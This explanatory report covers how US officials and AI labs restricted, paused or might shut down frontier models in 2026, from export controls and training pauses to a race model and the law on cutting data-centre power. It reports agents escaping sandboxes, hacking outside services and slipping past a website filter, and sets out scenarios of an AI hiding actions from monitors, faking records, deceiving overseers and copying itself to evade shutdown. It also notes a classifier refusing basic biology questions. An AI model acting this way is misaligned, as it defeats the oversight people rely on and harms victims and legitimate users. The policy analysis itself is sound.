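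Both powers exist, but nobody had used them this way. The hardest legal question is whether someone who uses a model over the internet has received an export, since the user gets replies to prompts but never receives the weights. Mayer Brown notes that the Bureau issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and that companies have relied on them since. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

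The government could argue that access to a model might eventually give away the technology, because competitors can put a huge number of questions to it and train their own models on the replies, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a deemed export, even though engineers can, with effort, work backwards from the program to its source code. Rozenshtein considers a different theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology, for instance if they explain how to build a cyberweapon. However, the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no particular kind of answer.

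The breadth of the order is also hard to defend. The regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence in named countries, but his letter applied to every foreigner in the world. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's statutory powers. A week later the government lifted the controls.

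Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible on its face, and the Harvard essay calls it "novel and uncertain", but neither disputes that the letter worked. Kessler told the committee that an "is informed" letter does not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick could therefore act without their agreement or first convincing a judge.

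### What Anthropic gave in return

Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. In a letter on 26 June, he wrote that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and that Anthropic's own foreign staff could use the model again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the list included over 100 US companies and federal agencies. The letter did not mention an exemption for Fable 5. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day.

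Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained within days that Fable 5 had become worse at coding and refused basic biology questions.

Anthropic promised the government more than the fix. In his letter of 30 June, quoted in The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity, and work with the government on releases of "Mythos, Fable, and future models". Anthropic's own list of promises includes giving government testers early access to new models and their safeguards, assigning staff to work with those testers, and providing a share of its computing power for government research. Baran (2026) reports in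 *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

The government used a restriction on two models to gain some influence over later ones. The conditions for lifting it covered security testing and reporting, and did not limit how capable Anthropic's next model could be. Anthropic launched another model, Claude Sonnet 5, on the day the controls ended.

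### GPT-5.6 and the customer list

While Anthropic was negotiating, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to hold back its next models, the GPT-5.6 family. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

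OpenAI agreed. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the first users were around 20 companies, all approved by the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that, in practice, OpenAI sent names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI said that the strongest model in the family had not reached the "critical" level of cyber capability under its safety framework, so the government was asking for more caution than the company's own rules required.

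The wider release came on 9 July. Altman told CNBC (2026) that government testers had found problems and that OpenAI had made "many changes" but had defended other behaviour it thought was good. He praised the testers' technical skill.

Lutnick sent no export order this time. The request was based on an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June, which told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show new models to the government for up to 30 days before release. The scheme did not yet exist when OpenAI complied. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval on a customer-by-customer basis* questions whether such a review is voluntary, and Kessler's testimony in July gave a reason for that doubt. Asked whether the government could make the next lab come forward, he answered that companies now knew the Bureau had "tools at our disposal"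 to limit the spread of their models.

The Anthropic order had therefore made later orders less necessary. While preparing its next flagship model, Astra, OpenAI submitted it for review. In September, Altman noted that the process was voluntary, then added, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). By then the White House had developed its framework but did not plan to publish it.

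### Objections to the way officials decided

Anthropic's statement on 12 June said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process, laid down in law and "grounded in technical facts". In an essay that month, before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had also argued that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against favouritism. Anthropic objected to the standard used for the order. It expects people to find some narrow jailbreak in any model, so if one were enough to justify a recall, no frontier lab could release anything new.

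CNA quotes Altman as saying that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". Testing checks whether a product is safe, but when the government approves a list of buyers, it also decides which firms get a better tool than their competitors. OpenAI said in its launch post that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default".

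Others objected that no published rule governed any of this. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said it had "no consistent rules". The Transformer opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* pointed out that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing ten days before the order. The critics have a strong case on fairness, but the absence of published standards, hearings and sign-offs also let Lutnick act in an evening. Anyone who wants a lawful process that can also handle an emergency has to decide which of those steps can wait until afterwards.

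Several groups complained that the shutdown helped China. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a letter in which more than a hundred technology and security executives told Lutnick that the ban had taken the best models from defenders and put American leadership in AI at risk. CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, wrote that the order angered Europeans "while Chinese competitors gain ground".

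None of these critics shows that customers moved to Chinese models during the 18 days, though so short a gap probably would have left little trace. A longer-term effect is more plausible, because foreign governments and companies learned that Washington could cut them off overnight. That gives them a reason to build their own models or buy from someone else. Open-weight models, many of them Chinese, don't carry this risk because nobody can recall them. The security argument is also weaker if Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, because a foreign attacker who lost Fable 5 already had a substitute.

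### How far the order reached

The order covered two models, both from Anthropic, and did not apply to the company's data centres. Anthropic kept the weights, so it could restore Fable 5 a day after the controls ended. Its American staff could lawfully keep using both models throughout. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8 or to a rival, and Greenberg Traurig's advice to business clients largely covered what to check before switching. Unlike the Atomic Energy Commission, which had controlled a whole industry, Lutnick could only keep two products from their customers while other companies kept operating.

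Even that much reach depended on Anthropic serving Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from machines that it or its partners control, which let it cut off every user centrally. Reddie points out that open-weight models have escaped export restrictions because nobody can contain them after release. A similar letter sent to the maker of an open-weight model after its release could not take the model offline.

Authority was the strongest part of Lutnick's position. His letter was legally doubtful, and Anthropic disagreed with it publicly, but the company obeyed within hours. Lutnick depended on that obedience, whereas Truman could rely on the armed forces not having the bombs. Anthropic had much to lose by refusing. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a "supply-chain risk", which followed its refusal to let the military use its models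 for surveillance or autonomous weapons. A company outside the United States, or one with less to lose, might have gone to court first or ignored the letter.

The government may have been willing to act partly because of hostility to Anthropic over the Pentagon dispute. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, celebrated the order. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that other companies could face limits too, though that request was polite and let OpenAI keep selling to approved customers.

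The government was willing to anger allies and much of its own technology industry, and to leave security teams without a tool they wanted. But the official who spoke to Axios had expected from the first day that the lockdown might need to last only a few weeks, and Rozenshtein thought the administration wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in American AI. When Lutnick announced the end of the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". An official with that goal has a reason to stop a product that looks dangerous and then get it back on sale quickly, but much less reason to hold back the whole American industry.

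## AI companies that paused alone and asked to slow down together, 2026

Lutnick's order kept two finished models from customers, but it did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. A lab's managers decide what it trains, and in 2026 managers at OpenAI and Anthropic halted some training without a government order. OpenAI's main pauses lasted from a few days to several weeks, and each ended when OpenAI judged its safeguards good enough. During the same months, the heads of both companies called for the whole industry to slow down.

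### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic was the first lab to publish rules for when it would pause training and releasing models. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 listed dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards Anthropic would need for each. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research institute GovAI, quote the company's description of the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

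On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and left the pledge out. It kept its existing safeguards but moved stronger ones, including protection of its model weights against theft by foreign states, into a list of industry-wide recommendations that it will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic explains in the July edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that if one lab paused while others carried on with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its chance to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

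In a post on the day of the change, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. It had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed the old thresholds. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. Longer laboratory trials have not settled the matter, because more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Governments had moved slowly, and some safeguards were beyond any single company. For example, Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of security for weights "currently not possible". Williams and Freund also write that crossing a threshold could force an expensive pause, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed one.

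The old pledge was weaker than many readers thought. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version went further. If another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own and would press the US government to act. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause.

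Anthropic still promises, in two cases, to delay a model that can automate, or greatly speed up, the work of top research teams. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and that Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. It has not promised to delay in a close race against a careless rival, when a pause would hurt it most. In April it added that it might pause in other cases too, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

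Anthropic's executives defended the change on competitive grounds. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks, "If Anthropic can't make the commitment, why should anyone else?" He reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

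Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but warmed to it, because they prefer an honest account of the constraints to a promise that nobody would keep. They still see a loss, because a real pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have pushed others to act. In place of the pledge, Anthropic will publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund doubt that calling the risk unacceptable in a report, and then defending the decision to go ahead, would have the same effect. They also think Anthropic's own reasoning should lead it to push harder for regulation.

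### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

In July, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

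OpenAI described its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). Right after the incident, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon provided a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

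OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it tightened the test environments and extended its monitoring. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed, which is how many models learn to work as agents. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, but smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

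A separate finding added to the delay. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability, a level GPT-5.6 had not reached. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no frontier lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over its hacking ability. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had volunteered its plans, so this time the government did not impose the restriction.

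OpenAI also decided when to start again. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reports that it restarted the large run on 28 August, once its new requirements were in place, while still holding back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. Two days later it released the model but limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes the model as the product of OpenAI's largest training run so far.

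OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that the new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. There is some evidence that the models also improved. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. The test gives agents very hard tasks, and they can cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the public version's safeguards, tried to reach those systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and Astra's training differed in several ways, so the result doesn't show how much the pause contributed.

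### The September pause and how it ended

On 20 September another OpenAI agent reached the live internet without permission. It was practising how to find obscure information using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it looked for ways round the restriction, found a gap in the system that filters website names, and sent questions to a public chatbot. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that an automatic shutdown did not trigger, and that staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours after receiving an alert.

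OpenAI ended that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. It announced the pause on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In its own report, however, OpenAI gave the network gap as the reason. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and expected to have to "hit pause" again.

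OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and disclosed this on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says the pause lasted 11 days, counting from the incident on 20 September. The wider pause had been public for only six days when it ended.

Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of its own agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying they found previously unknown flaws in software it uses and mistakes in how it had set up its services, which let agents escape and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and tightened its network. By its own standard, it had then met the conditions it set in September, although nobody outside the company had to agree. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation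 of top AI models* reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model that escaped.

In late September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted scope in internal tests. OpenAI has announced no end to the hold, which limits who can use a finished model rather than what the company can build next, as the training pauses did.

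### What Anthropic halted and what rivals released

Infosecurity Magazine reports that three of Anthropic's Claude models also hacked outside organisations, after reaching the internet from a test environment. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its own guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause.

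Twelve days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a narrower pause of its own. It had stopped outside cyber evaluations of its models and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise, for several weeks. Its February policy did not require this, so the policy was a poor guide to how Anthropic would respond to an accident, though it may still be a good guide to how the company would respond to a danger that had not yet caused one.

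Other companies kept releasing models. While OpenAI's largest run was on hold in August, news outlets reported the release of Meta's open-weight Muse Glimmer (Hindustan Times), Grok 4.6 from Elon Musk's company (9to5Mac), and an experimental model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek (Bloomberg). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. During OpenAI's second pause, Reuters reported the launch of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and 9to5Google reported on 30 September that Google had announced Gemini 4 Argon.

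Probably none of these companies had time to build a model in response to OpenAI's pauses, so the list does not show that they took advantage, only that none of them waited. When Astra came out, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison noted that it scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. But he also quoted a comparison by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, in which Astra only equalled OpenAI's previous model on general ability. It was five points behind Fable 5.1 and also trailed Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A delay of a few weeks matters more to a company that is behind than to one with a long lead.

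OpenAI and Anthropic could stop their own work at once because they controlled the machines and their staff obeyed, but neither could stop anyone else's work. Nick Mo, who runs the security firm Ridge Security Technology, told Infosecurity Magazine that open-weight models already have similar hacking abilities and that attackers are using them. John Strand, the owner of Black Hills Information Security, objected that the same companies had warned of the need for safeguards more than a year earlier and had not built them. OpenAI came closest to a conditional slowdown when it held its largest run pending stated safety requirements. But OpenAI wrote the requirements, judged whether it had met them, and applied them only to itself.

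### Attempts to slow down together

By mid-August all the frontier companies had signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Axios described "pacing" as the blander word the companies had settled on, and wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). ANI, an Indian news agency, reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside the labs, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company made a similar promise about pace, the step that would have required them to give up something their rivals might keep.

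Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had held back a model over safety and security, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example partly supports him, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all delayed something without an agreement. But each was dealing with a problem in its own systems. A company has much less reason to pause alone when the concern is that the whole industry is moving too fast.

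The federal government could have set the missing rule. President Trump had just agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He said people wanted to stop American progress because the country was ahead of China.

On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence instead. According to the Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Those terms concern how each company supervises itself, not how fast it builds. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

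Competition law makes it hard for the companies to write a stronger agreement themselves. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without asking whether they did any good. Safety is a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety.

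Labs may lawfully lobby together for a law that slows them all, and each may slow down on its own. But even a public offer to pause if others do carries some antitrust risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, for using a call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. A court might well be more lenient toward an agreement on shared safety tests than toward a limit on training. Still, company lawyers have good reason to worry about the most important part of Amodei's plan unless the government changes the law or makes the rule itself.

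### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical account of why labs cut corners, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives a summary of its rules. Each team has a capability c, between 0 and some maximum μ, which is how fast it could build a transformative AI if it took no precautions. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

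c − s,

and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. A disaster leaves every team with nothing.

If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e. The number e measures how much the teams mind losing to one another. It is 0 if they don't care who wins and 1 if losing is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and let the leader be ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to that team, because it wins 1 with that probability. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore overtakes whenever s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which is the same as

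s > Δ/e.

The leader can stay ahead only if its safety level is at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is how bad losing is compared with disaster. If its lead is 0.2 and losing is as bad as disaster (e = 1), the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the world faces an 80% chance of disaster. If e is 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4. Both teams take too few precautions because each weighs the risk of disaster against the risk of losing.

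Armstrong and his colleagues found that adding teams can increase the danger. The best team's lead over the next best tends to shrink as more teams join, and a team with a small lead can take few precautions without losing it. More surprisingly, they also found that the danger grows when the teams know more about one another's capabilities, because a team that can see a rival just behind it takes fewer precautions than it would if it were guessing. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half if neither knows either team's capability. If both teams know both capabilities, the average safety level falls to one third, because that is the average gap between the two capabilities.

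Anthropic's remaining promise to hold back while it has a significant lead fits this result, since a leader can use its lead to work on safety. But the teams in the model choose only once, so the model doesn't cover the choice the labs faced in 2026, which was whether to follow a rival that had already paused.

### An invented example with two labs

Imagine two equally matched labs that can each either race or pause. Winning is worth 10 and coming second is worth 4. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 7 on average. If both pause, they share the market, and that is also worth 7. A catastrophe costs each lab L. It happens with probability 10% if both race, 8% if only one does, and 2% if neither does. The expected result for one lab is then:

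| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab races** | 7 − 0.10L | 10 − 0.08L |
| **Lab pauses** | 4 − 0.08L | 7 − 0.02L |

If the rival races, the lab gives up 3 by pausing and cuts the expected loss from catastrophe by 0.02L, so pausing is worthwhile only if L is above 150. If the rival pauses, the lab still gives up 3 by pausing but cuts the expected loss by 0.06L, so pausing is worthwhile if L is above 50. The results below use one value of L below 50, one between 50 and 150, and one above 150.

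| L | Both race | Both pause | Lab races alone | Lab pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 | −3 | 5 | 2 | −4 |
| 200 | −13 | 3 | −6 | −12 |

When L is below 50, each lab races whatever the other does. At L = 30, both would prefer a joint pause, worth 6.4 each, to a race worth 4, but a lab whose rival has paused can get 7.6 by racing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting although both end up worse off. Neither lab would keep an agreement to pause, even one made honestly, unless someone could punish it for racing. A fine of more than 1.2 would stop a lab from racing against a paused rival, and one of more than 2.4 would make it pause even if the other lab raced without being fined. The Accord provides for no such penalty.

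*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma of this kind and then disputes it, partly by arguing that people overestimate what the winner gains. That estimate matters a lot in the example, because if winning alone were worth 8 instead of 10, a lab would race against a paused rival only when L was below about 17.

When L is between 50 and 150, each lab pauses only if the other does. At L = 100, pausing together is worth 5 to each lab and racing alone is worth 2, so neither wants to break a joint pause. But a lab that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing together is worth −3 and pausing alone is worth −4. Both labs can therefore get stuck in a race that neither wants. They can get out without an enforcer if each is confident enough that the other will stop.

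How much confidence they need depends on L. If q is the probability that the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

q > 75/L − 0.5.

At L = 100, a lab needs to think its rival is more than 25% likely to pause, and at L = 60, more than 75% likely.

Amodei's outside evaluators could provide this kind of assurance if they were allowed to tell a rival what they see. Without them, the rest of the world had to rely on OpenAI's word, and it did not hear until 23 October that training had restarted on 1 October. But evaluators would struggle to confirm a pause if they could not confirm a repair. The Straits Times reports that in a trial review, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them that it had fixed the flaws affecting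 its safeguards for released products, but they had not checked the fixes.

When L is above 150, each lab pauses whatever its rival does. At L = 200, pausing alone is slightly better than joining the race (−12 against −13), so a lab would pause without an enforcer or any assurance that its rival will too. Under these numbers the rival would also pause, but if it raced anyway, an 8% chance of catastrophe would remain, which few people would call safe.

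L is the loss each lab believes it would suffer in a catastrophe, not the loss to the world. Most of the victims would be outsiders, so a company that counts only its own losses might put L at 40 when the total damage was in the thousands. Its managers' estimates of the odds matter as much. If they think all three probabilities are half as high, the thresholds double to 100 and 300. Labs that agree about how bad a catastrophe would be could still choose differently if they disagree about how likely it is.

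The top range also exists only because one lab's pause lowers the risk, from 10% to 8%. With a dozen labs in the race, the reduction might be tiny. If it were zero, a lab would race whenever its rival did, however large L was. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a different model, in which companies that fear coming second deploy early regardless of the size of the disaster they risk. Anthropic goes further in its February policy, arguing that a careful lab that pauses alone may make the world less safe. In the example, the risk would then be above 10% when one lab pauses, and a lab that feared catastrophe more would be more inclined to race.

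Anthropic's argument is hard to test, and it suits a company that wants to keep building. It would be more persuasive if Anthropic showed how much its own safety research lowers the risk from other labs' models. Otherwise any lab that thinks it is more careful than its rivals could use the same argument to justify never stopping.

The pauses of July to September happened anyway because a lab loses little from a short pause. If a lab lost 0.3 instead of 3 by halting for a few weeks, and the halt reduced the risk by as much as a full pause, which is a generous assumption, stopping alone would be worthwhile for any L above 15. OpenAI also had reasons that the example leaves out, since its agents had broken into other people's computers and it was responsible for what they did next.

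## Who could cut the power to a data centre

If a company could not or would not stop its own AI, someone outside it would have to, and the obvious candidate is the company's electricity supplier. In a white paper for Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, Colgan and colleagues doubt that American officials could lawfully force a fast power cut, and they explain the obstacles.

The paper covers only the United States, and only an AI that acts on its own after human oversight has failed. Misuse and ordinary breakdowns are easier to handle because officials can order the system's owner to act. Colgan and colleagues call cutting the power "at best a weak backstop" and place it last of six steps because it is the least precise and the most costly.

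### The six steps

| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | The developer, or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies already run on machines the developer does not control |
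| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, the exchanges where networks meet, the data centre's landlord | Many firms must act, one missed route is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| Disconnect the building from the grid | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power takes over, or the AI uses computers abroad |

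Colgan and colleagues report that tests suggest AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have already obtained and used accounts unknown to their operators. The first two steps have therefore begun to look unreliable.

The grid matters most when the danger is moderate, because in a national catastrophe officials might ignore the legal obstacles. Colgan and colleagues imagine a moderate case in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and starts extracting payments. The developer cannot switch the AI off, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the hardware. The firm sees nothing wrong because the AI is falsifying its records.

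An incident reaches the last step only if the safeguards in the first five all fail. If each failed one time in ten and the failures were unrelated, all five would fail together once in 100,000 incidents. But Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause the failures itself, by deceiving or coercing the people who would order a shutdown or by tampering with the systems that would carry it out. The failures would then tend to happen together, and with the same failure rate for each step, the chance of all five failing could be as high as one in ten.

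### The people who hold the switches

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, calls the people in the middle column of the table "intervention owners". An intervention owner is whoever has technical control of a switch and can carry out an order to use it, which may not be the company that made the AI or the one that owns it. An intervention owner can block a single internet address or sever whole networks, and can disconnect one chip or an entire data centre.

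AI is harder to shut down in an emergency than a refinery or chemical plant, which engineers have long fitted with emergency shutdown systems. A refinery's owner controls both the sensor that detects the danger and the valve that stops the flow. In the example of the mid-sized firm, the victims know about the harm, the landlord controls the building, the utility controls the power line, and none of them necessarily knows that the others are involved. The utility sells electricity to the building, so it could not cut off the AI without cutting off every other tenant.

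Feldgoise and colleagues list what someone would have to work out before giving an order: where the incident is coming from, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the company can probably block the account. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator noticing may require owners who have never worked together to carry out several broad shutdowns at once.

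Some companies are trying to take people out of this process. Scribner reports that OpenAI overhauled its response system after the Hugging Face break-in and wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with an AI monitor watching its agents. That would save the time staff need to understand an alert. But the automatic shutdown failed to trigger in OpenAI's September incident, and such a system can shut down only machines the company can reach.

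Several bills in Congress would name an official who could order a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision.

### What the law allows

Utilities regularly disconnect customers for unpaid bills or dangerous wiring, and during shortages they black out whole districts in turn to save the rest of the grid. None of these powers gives an official the right to cut off a paying customer because of what its computers are doing. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that electricity law has no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a threat from a computing facility to people thousands of miles away.

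US federal emergency powers over electricity are mostly for keeping it flowing. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the Secretary of Energy can order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity in an emergency, but the section has no explicit provision for cutting anyone off. Texas comes closer with Senate Bill 6 of 2025, which requires new users of 75 megawatts or more, including large data centres, to accept equipment that lets utilities curtail their supply remotely when a shortage is forcing blackouts. The equipment could in principle stop an AI, but the law permits its use only to protect the grid.

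Colgan and colleagues regard the courts as the realistic route when private firms will not act. A judge could order the data centre's operator to switch the machines off, which is more precise than cutting the building's supply. Heatmap warns that the process might take long enough for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. A federal court may issue a temporary order without hearing the other side if the harm would otherwise come first. But most of the delay could come before the case reaches court, because somebody has to identify the building and gather evidence that the AI inside it is responsible. They would then have to persuade a judge who has probably never seen such a case.

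A President could also act first and defend the order later. In April 1952 Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that the President, who could decide alone whether to use the atomic bomb, had no power to seize the mills. By then the government had held them for nearly eight weeks. An AI emergency might be over in less time.

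Such an order depends on obedience, as Lutnick's letter to Anthropic did. The steel companies' own executives kept running the mills for the government under protest. A utility that received a legally doubtful order to cut off a data centre would have to weigh it against its contract with the customer and the lawsuits that might follow if another tenant's systems failed. It might well comply, but a day of calls between lawyers would be too long for an official who needs the power off within the hour.

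### When the grid connection fails

Data centres are built to keep running without the grid. Batteries take over at once and diesel generators start soon afterwards. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had two very large events of this kind.

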